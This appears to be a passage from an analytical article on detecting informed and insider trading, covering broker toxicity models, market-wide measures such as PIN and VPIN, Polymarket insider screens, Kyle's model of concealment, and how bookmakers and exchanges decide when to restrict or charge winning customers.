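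The broker uses these estimates to decide which trades to hold and which to pass on. If it sells euros to a client and does nothing else, it earns half the spread but loses money if the euro rises. It can instead pass the trade on by buying the same amount in the wider market. In Cartea and colleagues' simplified model, passing a trade on earns nothing, so the broker should hold it when

chance that the trade is toxic < (half the spread / price move if it is toxic)

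If half the spread is worth $50 and a toxic trade moves the price by $150, the broker should hold the trade if the chance that it is toxic is below one third. A broker that already owns a lot of euros should accept a higher chance when selling them, because the sale reduces its risk.

### Scoring the trade instead of the client

Cartea and colleagues tested this approach on euro–dollar trades at LMAX Broker, a currency broker, from June to October 2022. The six clients made 462,023 trades, and one of them made more than two thirds of the total.

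A client's purchase counts as toxic if, at any moment within a set period, the best bid in the market rises above the ask the client paid. A markout uses only the price at the end of the period.

If the price moves at random, the chance that a trade becomes toxic within G seconds is

2 × (1 − Φ(s / (σ√G)))

where s is the spread, σ the standard deviation of the price change in one second, and Φ the share of a bell curve that lies below a given point. If σ is half the spread, luck alone makes about 5% of trades toxic within a second and 80% within a minute. In the LMAX data, 6.6% were toxic within one second, 58.4% within 30 seconds and 69.0% within a minute.

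The ranking of clients also depended on the time horizon. One client had the highest share of toxic trades at one second (8.3%) but the lowest at 30 seconds (50.1%). A broker labeling clients as toxic or harmless would have reached opposite conclusions about this one at the two horizons, while scoring each trade avoids the need to label clients.

The researchers gave a neural network 183 facts about each trade. Most described the market just before the trade, such as how far prices had moved and how many orders were waiting on each side. Others described the client, including their holdings and the share of their earlier trades that had been toxic. The network estimated the chance that the trade would be toxic.

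Markets change, so the network has to keep learning, but retraining all of its roughly 38,700 adjustable numbers after every trade would take too long. The researchers' method, PULSE, first trains the network on a month of data, records how those numbers change, and finds the 20 main directions in which the earlier layers moved. It then updates the earlier layers only along those directions, while still adjusting all 100 numbers in the last layer. Each update takes less than a millisecond. PULSE can learn from a trade only after the time allowed has passed, because until then nobody knows whether the trade was toxic.

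At a 30-second limit, PULSE scored a toxic trade higher than a harmless one 62.5% of the time. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, did so 56.8% of the time, and logistic regression 50.0%, no better than guessing. A running average of past toxicity, which represented the common practice of labeling clients, also did about as well as guessing. But it gave nearly the same score to every trade, so it could hardly have ranked them. Separate averages for each client did better than the pooled one and would have been a fairer comparison.

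Removing client-specific information reduced PULSE's ability to predict the largest client's toxic trades by close to 20%. For most clients, though, a single network trained on everyone's trades did better than one trained on that client's trades alone, because it had more examples.

In a simulation of the hold-or-pass-on rule, PULSE earned the broker more than the other methods and avoided the most losses. With every trade set to €2,000, holding the median toxic trade would have cost about 14 cents, and holding the median harmless one would have earned about 16 cents. The simulation used the most profitable threshold for each method, chosen after the fact, and assumed that passing trades on would not move the market. A real broker would have to set the threshold in advance, so the results are better evidence for the ranking of the methods than for the size of the profit.

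### Learning from informed clients

A broker that recognizes an informed client can do more than avoid the client's trades. Cartea and Sánchez-Betancourt (2025), in *A Simple Strategy to Deal with Toxic Flow*, show how it could work out what the client knows. In their model, the client has a private signal of where the price is heading, and the best strategy is to trade at the speed

speed = A × signal − B × current holdings

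where A and B are positive constants. The client buys faster when the signal is strong and slows down as holdings grow, to limit risk. A broker that knows the constants and sees the client's trades can reverse the formula:

signal = (speed + B × current holdings) / A

Suppose A is 2 and B is 0.5. A client who buys 10 units a minute and owns none has a signal of 5. A client who buys at the same speed but already owns 20 has a signal of 10, since only a stronger signal would justify adding to that position so quickly. The broker can then buy in the wider market, both for itself and to close the losing position it took on by selling to the client.

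The broker may even want to offer a discount to attract more of the client's trades. The paper calculates the discount that best balances the information gained from those trades against the losses on them. Similarly, Prime Sports told the Massachusetts regulator about using skilled customers' bets to correct its odds.

The model assumes that the broker already knows which clients are informed, and that those clients trade without considering what the broker learns from their trades. Cartea and colleagues mention that a broker could look for informed clients by making its price slightly worse. A client who buys anyway may be informed.

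### Measures for a whole market

Before researchers had data that identified traders, they tried to estimate how much informed trading there was in a stock as a whole. David Easley, Nicholas Kiefer, Maureen O'Hara and Joseph Paperman developed the best-known measure, the probability of informed trading (PIN), in 1996. It assumes that ordinary purchases and sales arrive at about the same steady rate, and that informed traders add orders on one side on days when they have private news. If a is the share of days with such news, μ the number of informed orders on those days, and ε the number of ordinary purchases per day (and also of ordinary sales), then

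PIN = aμ / (aμ + 2ε)

If private news arrives on 40% of days, informed traders place 50 orders on each of those days, and ordinary traders make 80 purchases and 80 sales every day, then an average of 20 out of 180 daily orders are informed, and PIN is 11%. An analyst estimates the frequency of private news and the rates of informed and ordinary orders from how often daily purchases and sales are badly out of balance.

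In 2012 Easley, Marcos López de Prado and O'Hara proposed VPIN, a faster version for electronic markets. It divides trading into blocks of equal volume and averages the imbalance between purchases and sales over recent blocks. A block of 1,000 contracts with 700 purchases and 300 sales has an imbalance of 400/1,000, or 0.4. The three researchers reported that VPIN was unusually high before the "flash crash" of May 6, 2010, when American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes, and suggested that it could warn of similar events.

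Torben Andersen and Oleg Bondarenko disputed this in 2014. They found that VPIN peaked after the crash, not before it, and predicted short-term price swings poorly. Its limited predictive power came mainly from a mechanical link to trading volume. An imbalance can also occur when a large investor sells for reasons unrelated to private information.

Nechepurenko's Information Leakage Score is a similar measure for prediction markets. It divides the price change from a market's opening to just before the news by the total change from opening to settlement. If a contract opens at 10 cents, stands at 40 cents just before the news and settles at a dollar, the score is 0.30/0.90, or 33%. One insider, a group, or hundreds of people responding to a rumor could have caused the early rise, and none of these measures can identify the accounts responsible.

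### Looking for insiders on Polymarket

Insiders are hard to find because they may bet only once, though each of their bets is stronger evidence than a slightly skilled trader's. An insider who is certain of the outcome wins every time, while anyone else who buys at a fair price of 10 cents wins 10% of the time. A single win therefore multiplies the odds that the buyer is an insider by ten. If one buyer in 100 is an insider, a win raises the odds from 1:99 to about 1:10. It would take three independent wins to raise them to about 10:1.

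Researchers try to make up for this by combining several signs. Mitts and Ofir, in *From Iran to Taylor Swift*, published in March 2026, screened Polymarket's markets from February 2024 to February 2026. They scored each combination of a wallet and a market, because an insider may know about one event and nothing else. The score combines five signals:

- the size of the bet compared with others in the market
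- its size compared with the trader's other bets
- its profit
- how soon before the event it came
- how consistently the trader bet on one side

The screen flagged 210,718 cases, in which the traders won 69.9% of the time and made about $143 million in unusual profit. One flagged wallet, Magamyman, made about $553,000 betting on an American strike on Iran. It placed its first bet 71 minutes before news of the February 2026 attack, at a price that implied a 17% chance.

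The researchers report that the win rate was more than 60 standard deviations above chance. That figure partly reflects the sample size: with 210,718 independent cases, an excess of even one percentage point would be about nine standard deviations. Profit was also one of the signals for flagging cases, so the flagged traders would have won unusually often even if none of them had private information.

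The average unusual profit was only about $680 per flagged case, so it is hard to believe that all 210,718 cases involved insiders. Mitts and Ofir consider the $143 million almost certainly an underestimate, because the screen ignores sales and positions below $500 and misses insiders who keep their bets small. But the total also includes the profits of lucky traders, so it is an underestimate only if most of the flagged traders were informed.

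"Informed" is also a broad term here and can include traders whose edge comes from skill. In Columbia Law School's *Professor Joshua Mitts on Prediction Markets and Informed Trading*, Mitts applies it to people who built detailed county-by-county models of the 2024 presidential election, because nobody else had their forecasts. An exchange looking for misconduct would have no reason to pursue these modelers.

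### Longshots and "Orcas"

The nonprofit Anti-Corruption Data Collective (ACDC) used a simpler test in its April 2026 report. It looked for longshot bets, which it defined as purchases by one wallet totaling at least $2,500 within an hour at an average price of 35 cents or less. If prices are fair, these bets should win no more than 35% of the time. Across all markets, 14% of the 66,425 longshot bets won. The win rate was 23.5% in election markets and 51.8% in markets on military and defense matters.

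Prices alone can't explain a rate of 51.8% unless they were badly wrong, which they may have been. ACDC acknowledges that longshot bets on Donald Trump did well in 2024 because the market underestimated his chance of winning, and traders could have underestimated the chance of war in the same way. Many of the bets were also about the same few events. Before the American strike on Iran on June 21, 2025, Polymarket had separate contracts for each day, and the strike settled three of them at once. The 51.8% is therefore based on far fewer independent outcomes than bets.

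ACDC also found that winning longshots in military markets outnumbered losing ones in most of the last 12 hours before a market closed. Early closing explains part of this pattern. A market on whether a strike will happen by Friday closes early if the strike happens on Tuesday, so every "Yes" bet in its final hours wins. If no strike happens by Friday, a "Yes" bet made on Tuesday loses, but it doesn't fall in the final hours because the market stays open until Friday.

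A better test compares the hours before an attack with similar hours when no attack followed. The June 2025 contracts allow a rough version. Bettors placed one longshot bet on "Yes" in the contracts for Thursday and Friday, when there was no strike, and 19 in those for Saturday, Sunday and Monday, mostly in the hours before the strike. Eight wallets made $1.8 million from these bets. The attackers had used decoy bombers to disguise the timing, so it is harder to explain this much well-timed betting as a response to the news.

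In election markets, where ACDC considers insider trading unlikely, 11% of wallets that bet on longshots won at least 90% of those bets. The share was 18% in markets whose outcomes depend on a small group of officials, such as a military command. If the 11% reflects only luck and skill, and these produce near-perfect records at the same rate in both kinds of market, they would account for about three fifths of such records in the markets that depend on officials.

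The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Classifying Insider Trading Risk* (August 2026) sorted 12,355 wallets that had placed longshots. It labeled 556 of them "Orcas", which bet on only one or two types of market and won at least 75% of their longshots. The rest were 3,278 high-volume "Whales", 760 partly automated "Bots" and 7,761 "Small Fish".

The 152 Orcas in military markets made about $8 million and won 97.2% of the time on average (Gillison, 2026, *Exclusive-More than 150 Polymarket wallets may have traded on military secrets*). Accounts needed a high win rate to count as Orcas, so the 97.2% adds little evidence. The accounts' ages are more informative because they weren't part of the definition. More than half of all Orcas placed their first longshot within two days of opening an account, according to the Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Prediction market traders mimic potential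 military insiders, threatening operational security*. But newcomers drawn in by the news would also fit this pattern, just as they would fit Gómez-Cram and colleagues' rule for new accounts.

### What the known cases show

Two of these screens gave opposite results in the best-documented case, the only one that allows a comparison. Gillison reports that Van Dyke, the soldier charged over the Maduro bets, is not among the 152 military Orcas because he built up his position too slowly. But the rule that Gómez-Cram and colleagues used for suspected insiders flagged an account whose profit matched the indictment. Van Dyke had pleaded not guilty as of August 2026.

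There are few other cases to learn from. Israeli authorities have indicted a civilian and a military reservist over bets based on classified information, and US prosecutors have indicted a Google engineer. By August the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the US regulator that claims authority over prediction markets, had brought charges in at least three cases. So few prosecutions can't establish the precision of screens that flag between 152 and 210,718 cases, especially since investigators may never have examined most of the flagged cases.

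The people prosecutors charge are also probably not typical insiders. Mitts describes Van Dyke as the exception because he used a personal email address and was easy to trace. Even if a screen caught every careless insider, it could still miss most of those who are more careful.

The Anti-Corruption Data Collective says its Orca profile captures most of the worst cases that journalists had already reported. This is weak confirmation, because journalists found many of those cases by looking for the same pattern of large, well-timed longshot bets. Both methods would therefore tend to find the same wallets even if the owners were innocent.

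Further evidence can weaken a suspicion of insider trading, as it did in a dispute in November 2026. The New York Times reported that researchers at Vanderbilt University had flagged large bets on the Nebraska and Michigan Senate races, placed before the release of polls that favored the trader's candidates. Abrams (2026), in *Onchain data casts doubt on insider-trading theory in NYT's 'suspicious' election betting*, traced wallets that seemed to belong to the same trader and found a long history of large, risky trades. The trader may also have bet $153,000 on the Nebraska race on Kalshi, a rival exchange, about ten minutes after the poll came out. Two experts who reviewed these findings said the evidence didn't strongly suggest foul play, though that doesn't prove the trader had no advance access to the polls.

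The trader also kept the bets until Election Day. Someone who had seen a poll early would know that the price was about to jump, but not who would win, and could be expected to sell after the jump. Holding a position is more suspicious when the trader's supposed secret would reveal the outcome itself. ACDC treats it as a warning sign in military markets, where a trader who knows that an attack is coming has no reason to sell early. Four of the eight wallets that won longshot bets on the June 2025 strike sold almost nothing.

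An exchange can get better evidence by finding out who its customers are. *Polymarket Military Trades May Be Broadcasting Insider Signals to Bots and Whales* (Chepkova, 2026) reports that Kalshi requires government-issued identification and has introduced employment checks for selected markets. A customer's job is more direct evidence than a trade's timing of whether they could have known a secret, though it doesn't prove misconduct either. Researchers who trace the money behind trades on Polymarket's international site often reach a company that pools thousands of customers' funds, and only an authority with subpoena power can learn which customer was involved.

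### When others copy the suspect

Anyone can watch Polymarket's ledger for suspicious bets and copy them, and some AI bots exist to do this. Gillison reports that an Orca bet on American military action hours before the June 2025 strike, and that a Bot and a Whale then placed similar bets of $200,000 and $100,000.

This was part of a wider pattern, according to the Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Classifying Insider Trading Risk*. Orcas bet first around major military events, and Whales and Bots followed. Orcas had the highest returns, but Whales and Bots had far more money and took most of the total profit.

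Copiers look a lot like insiders because they also place large, winning bets on an unlikely outcome shortly before it happens. A screen based on size, timing and profit could easily flag them, although they know only what someone else bought. If the screen ranks suspects by profit, the largest copier may rank above the insider.

Copying also distorts markouts. If an uninformed trader's purchase at 10 cents attracts followers who push the price to 20 cents, the first trader will have an excellent markout even if the event never happens. The followers may take the rise as confirmation and buy more. A broker that measured the markout over a few minutes would conclude that the first trader was informed, and the mistake would become clear only at settlement.

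The order of the trades can help tell a copier from an insider, since a copier must trade after the source. A habitual copier will probably also have followed many other wallets, including some that lost, whereas an insider doesn't need to follow anyone. But the ledger doesn't record conversations. Two wallets that buy a minute apart may belong to an insider and a copier, two people who received the same tip, or one person.

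## When a superior actor hides its advantage

The tests described so far work best on customers who behave the same way whether or not anyone is looking for them. A superior actor who expects a test can trade less, wait for a better moment or mix in some bad bets. Each tactic usually costs the actor money, and a few simple models show how much.

### Hiding among other people's orders

In Glosten and Milgrom's model, the dealer protects itself from informed customers by widening its spread, and every order is the same size. *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (Kyle, 1985) instead lets the informed trader choose how much to trade.

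One insider knows exactly what an asset will be worth. Other people, called noise traders, buy or sell random amounts for reasons unrelated to its value. Dealers see only the total of all orders, and competition makes them set a price at which they break even on average. The insider has to choose an order before knowing what the noise traders will do.

Let v be the asset's true value, p0 the value dealers expect beforehand, and σ_v the standard deviation of the true value around p0. The noise traders' total order averages zero and has a standard deviation of σ_u. Suppose dealers raise the price by λ for each unit of the total order:

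price = p0 + λ × total order

An insider who orders x units then expects a profit of

x × (v − p0 − λx)

The insider's expected profit is highest when x = (v − p0) / (2λ), so the insider stops buying when the expected price is halfway from p0 to the true value v. If β = 1/(2λ), the order is β(v − p0).

Dealers know that the insider reasons this way. To break even, they must set λ to the amount by which one more unit in the total order raises their best estimate of the value:

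λ = βσ_v² / (β²σ_v² + σ_u²)

Both conditions hold only if β²σ_v² = σ_u². The variance of the insider's orders then equals the variance of the noise, which is everyone else's orders combined. Therefore β = σ_u/σ_v and λ = σ_v/(2σ_u).

Suppose dealers expect a share to be worth $100, with a standard deviation of $10, and the noise traders' total order has a standard deviation of 1,000 shares. The insider trades 100 shares for each dollar of mispricing, and each share in the combined order of the insider and noise traders moves the price by half a cent. If the true value is $115, the insider buys 1,500 shares at an expected price of $107.50 and expects to make $11,250. Buying 3,000 shares would raise the expected price to $115 and leave no expected profit. Averaged over all possible values, the insider's profit is half the product of the two standard deviations, or $5,000.

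Half of the variation in the total order comes from the insider, so the price reveals half of what the insider knows. The dealers' uncertainty falls from a variance of 100 to 50, or from a standard deviation of $10 to about $7.

If the amount of noise trading doubles, the insider trades twice as much and earns twice as much, but the price still reflects half of the insider's information. Kyle describes noise trading as "camouflage" for this reason. With the same total amount of noise, an insider who can trade continuously earns twice as much as one who can place only a single order, but by the end of trading the price reflects everything the insider knew.

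### What changes when the trader has a name

Kyle's insider can hide its advantage because trading is anonymous, but a bookmaker or currency broker sees each account's orders separately. If a dealer in the example knew that the insider had placed the order for 1,500 shares, it could divide by 100 to get $15 and conclude that the share was worth $115.

*Strategic Learning and Trading in Broker-Mediated Markets* (Agsha, Drissi and Sánchez-Betancourt, 2024) simulates a broker that trades with one informed client and other, uninformed clients. When the broker estimated the informed client's private signal from that client's trades, its extra profit was about as large as its transaction costs. When it used only market prices, it did no better than a broker following a fixed rule, because random price changes hid the signal. The paper concludes that informed traders need to conceal their information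 or divide their trades among brokers. However, the simulation leaves out the hard part of detection, identifying the informed client, because the broker already knows which client is informed.

An insider who can't stay anonymous can still make trades harder to interpret. *Public Disclosure and Dissimulation of Insider Trades* (Huddart, Hughes and Levine, 2001) extends Kyle's model to insiders who must publicly report each trade after making it, as regulations require of some company insiders. If the insider followed Kyle's rule, the first report would reveal the true value and end the insider's advantage. But if dealers took the report at face value, the insider could mislead them with a false first order and profit from the wrong price in the next round. The insider's best strategy is therefore to add a random amount to every order except the last, a practice Huddart and colleagues call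 dissimulation.

Yan, Yang and colleagues, in *Kyle Meets Friedman*, give general formulas that include this model as a special case. If there are N rounds with equal amounts of noise trading, the random part of the insider's order in round n accounts for this share of its variance:

(N − n) / (N − n + 1)

The share is one half in the first of two rounds and nine tenths in the first of ten. In every round, the insider's orders still vary exactly as much as the noise traders' orders.

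Even an insider who knows the value exactly will often trade in the wrong direction. By these formulas, a quarter of the insider's first orders go the wrong way when there are two rounds, and about 40% do when there are ten. An analyst who checked only first orders in the ten-round case would see a trader who was right about 60% of the time.

With two rounds and the numbers used earlier, the randomness reduces the insider's average first-round profit by 29%, from the $5,000 earned by revealing everything at once to about $3,500. In return, the insider keeps half of the information for the second round and earns about $7,100 in total. As the number of rounds grows, the insider's total profit approaches half of what it would be without disclosure.

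Yan and colleagues found that an insider who expects plenty of new private information uses everything available now and adds no randomness to hide it. Someone who learned something new every day could therefore trade on it openly and be right every day, whereas a person with only one secret would trade erratically.

That conclusion depends on dealers responding only by changing the price. A bookmaker can also reduce a customer's maximum bet to a few dollars, so a skilled bettor with a new forecast every day has a reason to hide too. Unlike the insider in these models, who conceals only the information itself, the bettor has to conceal being informed at all.

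### A test on trades known to be informed

Kyle's model also suggests a way to look for informed trading across a whole market. The more an insider knows relative to the noise, the larger λ should be. Researchers often estimate λ from how far a share price moves when purchases outnumber sales, and treat a high value as a sign of informed trading. They can rarely check this inference, because they don't know which trades were informed.

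*Do Prices Reveal the Presence of Informed Trading?* (Collin-Dufresne and Fos, 2015) identified informed trades using activist investors' own reports. During the study period, an investor who acquired more than 5% of an American company's shares and wanted to influence its management had ten days to file a Schedule 13D, which had to list the investor's trades over the previous 60 days. The final sample covered 3,126 filings from 1994 to 2010, according to Jadhav's (2016) summary.

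The activists clearly had valuable information, since they knew they were about to intervene. Share prices rose about 6% more than the market from ten days before the filing to one day after it. The activists' trades were also large enough to notice, making up around a quarter of a stock's trading volume on the days they traded.

Yet the standard measures pointed the wrong way. Collin-Dufresne and Fos (2016), in *Insider trading, stochastic liquidity, and equilibrium prices*, compare days within the 60-day period:

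| | Days when the activist traded | Other days |
|---|---|---|
| Return above the market | 0.64% | −0.04% |
| Share of the company's stock that changed hands | 1.91% | 0.77% |
| Estimated λ, in millionths | 14.3 | 20.2 |

Prices rose when activists bought, but λ, a measure of price impact, was 29% lower. The probability of informed trading (PIN), which needs a longer period to estimate, averaged 0.44 in the 60 days before a filing, down from 0.49 in the same period a year earlier. An analyst relying on either measure would have concluded that informed trading had decreased.

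Activists' timing helps explain this. They were more likely to buy when market-wide trading was heavy and when share prices were falling. In the 2012 working paper, Collin-Dufresne and Fos describe how Carl Icahn's investment fund bought almost 7.5% of Chesapeake Energy that spring. It traded on only 18 days. On those days, a measure of how much the price moves per dollar traded was 38% lower than on the other days in the period. At the average price in the month after the filing, the fund's stake was worth about $92 million more than it had cost.

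Kyle's formulas predict this pattern if noise trading varies. When the standard deviation of noise trading (σ_u) doubles, price impact (λ) halves and the insider trades twice as much, so measured price impact is lowest when informed trading is heaviest. Activists' purchases might also attract other traders and make a share easier to trade, but this can't fully explain the pattern, because the activists also responded to market-wide trading volume, which they were unlikely to have caused.

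Activists also chose how to trade. Fos explains that they often placed orders that waited for a seller, especially before they reached 5%. The standard measures assume instead that informed traders are in a hurry and accept whatever price is on offer. The usual method classifies a trade by who accepted the price, so it can record an activist's purchase as a sale.

An activist can be patient because its secret lasts. *Trading ahead of barbarians' arrival at the gate* points out that the activist largely sets its own deadline, whereas someone who has seen tomorrow's earnings report must trade today. Ahern's *Do Proxies for Informed Trading Measure Informed Trading?* tested the standard measures on illegal insider trades. When the information was short-lived, two measures reliably predicted the trades: the imbalance between purchases and sales, and the effective spread, which is based on the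 gap between the price paid and the midpoint. When the information was long-lasting, none of the measures worked, because the insiders had time to wait for favorable conditions.

The trades may still leave traces elsewhere. *Informed Trading in the Stock Market and Option Price Discovery* (2021) found that option prices implied lower future volatility on days when activists bought shares, before the public knew about the purchases, and volatility did fall by about 10% when the activists filed. *Informed Trading Intensity* (Bogousslavsky, Fos and Muravyev, 2024) trained a machine-learning model on trades known to be informed. The model's score rises before earnings reports, mergers and other news, partly because it uses volume and volatility together. That makes it a better measure for a market as a whole, but a higher average score before news doesn't show how often the model is wrong about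 a particular day or who was trading.

The activist's broker could have detected the advantage much more easily, because it would have seen weeks of purchases of one stock followed by a jump in the price. The markout would have been large over two months, though it might have looked ordinary over a few minutes. But all the purchases depended on a single event, so the broker would have had only one independent observation.

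### The price of concealment

An operator that scores accounts can limit how much a hidden advantage earns, even if it never identifies the account holder. Suppose it flags any account whose average profit per bet is more than k standard errors above zero. The standard error is the sd/√n from the earlier sample-size calculation, so after n bets an unflagged account can have an average profit of at most k × sd/√n. Multiplying by n gives its total profit:

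undetected profit ≤ k × sd × √n

For a threshold of three standard errors and 10,000 even-money bets of equal size, the limit is 3 × 1 × 100, or 300 stakes, which averages 3% of the stake per bet.

The limit applies however the account holder hides. For example, a card counter who sometimes bets heavily at a bad count weakens the link between bets and cards but gives up some edge each time. A bettor with a 5% edge can expect a profit of 500 stakes from 10,000 bets, and would have to give up 200 of them to stay at the limit.

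The profit an account can make without exceeding the limit grows with the square root of the number of bets, so four times as many bets allow only twice the profit. Over a million bets, the account can make 3,000 stakes, an average of 0.3% of a stake per bet. A bettor who expected to make 50,000 stakes over those bets would have to give up 94% of that profit to stay within the limit.

A profit test, however, places no burden on most people. An account with a 5% edge needs an average of (3/0.05)², or 3,600, bets to reach the threshold. At ten bets a week, that takes about seven years, and until then the account's owner has little reason to hide from this test.

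The operator can lower this limit by scoring bets against a benchmark such as closing line value. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.05, the limit on 10,000 bets falls to 3 × 0.05 × 100, or 15 stakes, and the account with a 5% edge reaches the threshold after about nine bets.

Using several accounts has the opposite effect. If someone has 100 accounts that the operator hasn't linked, and each makes 10,000 bets, the limit is 100 × 300, or 30,000 stakes. If the operator links them, it can test all one million bets together, and the limit falls to 3,000. The table gives the maximum undetected advantage, in stakes, at k = 3:

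| | Scored by profit (sd = 1) | Scored by benchmark (sd = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| One account, 10,000 bets | 300 | 15 |
| 100 unlinked accounts, 10,000 bets each | 30,000 | 1,500 |
| The same 100 accounts, linked | 3,000 | 150 |

More generally, if someone divides N bets equally among m unlinked accounts, the limit is

k × sd × √(N × m)

Dividing 10,000 bets among 100 accounts therefore raises the limit from 300 stakes to 3,000, which lets each account average 30% per bet without being flagged. Few bettors have an edge close to that, so the test would no longer restrain most of them. These limits are maximums, and an account holder still needs a real edge to reach them.

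Tightening the threshold helps much less. Lowering k from 3 to 2 reduces the limit on one account from 300 stakes to 200, but raises the share of accounts with no edge that are flagged from about one in 741 to one in 44. Reducing the limit to 15 stakes through the threshold alone would require a k of 0.15, which would flag 44% of accounts with no edge. A better benchmark makes the same reduction with no increase in false flags, and linking 100 accounts reduces their combined limit by a factor of ten. An operator with limited resources should therefore improve its benchmark and account linking before it tightens its threshold.

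### How far the limit holds

The limit applies to actual profit, which includes luck, so an account holder whose expected profit equals the limit has about an even chance of exceeding it. To keep the chance of a flag after 10,000 bets to 5%, the account holder has to keep expected profit at or below (3 − 1.645) × 100, or about 136 stakes. Hiding reliably therefore means giving up more profit than the simple formula suggests.

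Checking more often tightens the limit, since the account must also be below 30 stakes after its first 100 bets. But it also gives ordinary customers more chances to cross the threshold by luck, which raises the false positive rate.

The choice of zero as the baseline also matters. Random betting on 110-to-100 terms loses about 4.5% of the amount staked. If the bookmaker instead flags accounts that do three standard errors better than that, the limit after 10,000 bets is a loss of about 150 stakes. The bookmaker would then flag every profitable account, but also many customers who were still losing money to it.

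If the 10,000 bets come in groups of ten that win or lose together, the standard error is √10 times as large. An operator that corrects for this has to raise the limit from 300 stakes to about 950. If it leaves the limit at 300, far more ordinary accounts will cross it by luck.

A precise score is useful only if it measures the decisions that produce the profit. The benchmark's limit of 15 stakes applies only to the advantage it can measure, so an insider whose secret never affects the closing odds could make much more. Engine agreement had a similar weakness against chess players who got one well-chosen engine move per game.

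Linking accounts helps only when the links are right. Suppose an operator wrongly groups one bettor who has a 5% edge with 99 ordinary customers who lose 4.5%, and everyone bets equally often. The group loses 4.4% on average, which hides the skilled bettor. If the operator restricts the whole group because of that one account, it wrongly restricts the other 99 customers.

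## Acting on a suspicion: thresholds, errors and incentives

A bookmaker can profit from restricting 99 ordinary customers to stop one skilled bettor. If it expects to earn £20 from each ordinary customer and lose £2,000 to the skilled one, closing all 100 accounts gives up £1,980 and saves £2,000. A chess federation with equally strong evidence could not justify banning 99 honest players to catch one cheater, because a wrongful ban does far more harm than a wrongly closed betting account.

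### When to act

Let p be the probability, given all the evidence, that an account belongs to the group the operator is looking for. L_F is the cost of acting wrongly, and L_M is the cost of failing to act when action was right. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × L_F, and doing nothing has an expected cost of p × L_M, so the operator should act when

p > L_F / (L_F + L_M)

The bookmaker's threshold is 20 / (20 + 2,000), or about 1%. If a chess body considers a wrongful ban 100 times worse than a missed cheater, its threshold is 100/101, or about 99%. The figure of 100 is a moral judgment that nobody can measure, but any similar figure also gives a high threshold, such as 98% for a figure of 50.

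The currency broker's rule for passing on trades uses the same formula. In the earlier example, L_F is $50 and L_M is $100, so the threshold is one third.

How much evidence an operator needs also depends on the base rate. In terms of odds, the evidence must raise p/(1 − p) from its starting value to L_F/L_M. This table uses Regan's estimates of how common cheating is in chess and assumes that one bettor in 500 is skilled:

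| | Base rate | Act above | Evidence must multiply the odds by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bookmaker | 0.2% | 1% | 5 |
| Online chess | 2% | 99% | 4,900 |
| In-person chess | 0.01% | 99% | 1,000,000 |

A few bets at unusually good prices could supply a factor of 5. If the base rate were above 1%, the bookmaker would lose money on the average new customer and should restrict everyone from the start.

In chess, even a test that caught every cheater would need a z-score threshold of about 3.5 online and 4.75 in person for 99% of the flagged players to be cheaters. A score of 2.50, which FIDE accepts alongside evidence from the playing site, multiplies the odds that a player cheated by at most about 160. To reach 99% at an in-person tournament, the other evidence would have to multiply the odds by about another 6,000. Finding a phone hidden in the player's shoe might do that, but an opponent's complaint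 wouldn't.

At a threshold of 99%, doubts about the method can matter more than luck. If 2% of the players with extreme scores are honest but have outdated ratings, the probability that a flagged player cheated is at most 98%, which is below the threshold.

### Limits, closures and confiscated winnings

An operator can usually choose among several actions, each with its own threshold. Suppose the bookmaker cuts an account's maximum bet to a tenth of the normal amount. A skilled bettor then costs it £200 instead of £2,000. An ordinary customer still brings in £15 of the original £20, because most of their bets were already below the new maximum. The expected values are:

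- no restriction: 20(1 − p) − 2,000p
- limit: 15(1 − p) − 200p
- closure: 0

The limit is better than no restriction once p exceeds about 0.3%, and closure is better than the limit only above 7%. A bookmaker that thinks a customer has a 3% chance of being skilled should therefore limit the account but keep it open.

The Massachusetts Gaming Commission's rules similarly set stricter requirements for harsher actions. A sportsbook may hold a suspicious bet while it investigates, but needs the commission's approval to cancel it. Before confiscating money from someone it suspects is barred from betting, such as a minor or a person betting on another's behalf, it must establish that the person is barred. If it can't, the rules presume that the person isn't. A sportsbook can limit a customer's future bets without proving anything.

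A DraftKings employee wrongly marked a baseball player as not taking part, which let a customer combine related bets on the player's hits at inflated odds. The customer staked $12,950 on 27 combinations, won 24 of them and was due $934,148, according to *Massachusetts To Require Operators To Inform Patrons If, Why They Are Limited* (Dorson, 2025). DraftKings asked to cancel the affected parts of the bets, which would have reduced its payout by about $838,000.

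DraftKings argued that the customer had knowingly exploited the error. It pointed to the repeated bets, to deposits larger than all the customer's earlier ones combined, and to a relative in New Jersey who made similar bets. The commission's staff agreed that the repetition might suggest awareness, but found no direct evidence of it. The commission refused the request, partly because it thought DraftKings should have caught its own mistake. New Jersey's regulator also refused, while Pennsylvania's approved the request. DraftKings could have limited the customer on the same evidence without asking any regulator.

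### Who profits from winners

A bookmaker makes money by excluding customers who beat its prices, but an exchange can charge them instead. In 2008 the betting exchange Betfair introduced a "premium charge" of 20% on its most successful customers, which it said covered the cost of giving them a platform to profit from. Three years later it raised the maximum to 60%. According to Horse Racing Nation's *Betfair to charge big bettors more*, the increase applied to customers with lifetime profits above £250,000 who had bet in more than 1,000 markets and generated relatively little commission. Betfair said the increase would protect smaller players.

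Betfair replaced the charge in January 2025 with an "Expert Fee", described in Racing Post's *Betfair to introduce new commission system for 2025*. It depends on gross profit over the past 52 weeks:

| Gross profit over 52 weeks | Fee rate |
|---|---|
| Less than £25,000 | None |
| £25,000–£100,000 | 20% |
| More than £100,000 | 40% |

Betfair can calculate its fee on winning customers from their wins and losses, without deciding whether they are skilled, lucky or automated. Lucky winners pay too, but they can keep betting, and the fee stops when their profits fall. The old charge depended on lifetime profit, so one good period could affect what a customer paid for much longer.

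Charging winners too much can also hurt an exchange, since some of them offer the prices that other customers accept. The amount traded on British horse races at Betfair had fallen every year since 2016, and the company said it wanted to increase trading. Professional gambler Neil Channing blamed the decline on financial checks that made it hard for people who offer prices to keep enough money in their accounts.

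A currency broker can accept an informed client's trade, pass on the risk and still use what it learns. The client may never know that the broker treats their trades differently. Mistakes therefore do the broker little harm, but outsiders are also unlikely to notice or report them.

These incentives affect what operators measure. A bookmaker needs to know whether a group of restricted accounts would have cost it money overall. It has little reason to pay to find out how many of them were ordinary when each mistake costs it £20. An exchange can manage its fees by tracking profits and trading volume, and may not look closely for insiders unless regulators or worried customers push it to. A broker has a strong reason to measure markouts accurately because it makes a new decision on every trade.

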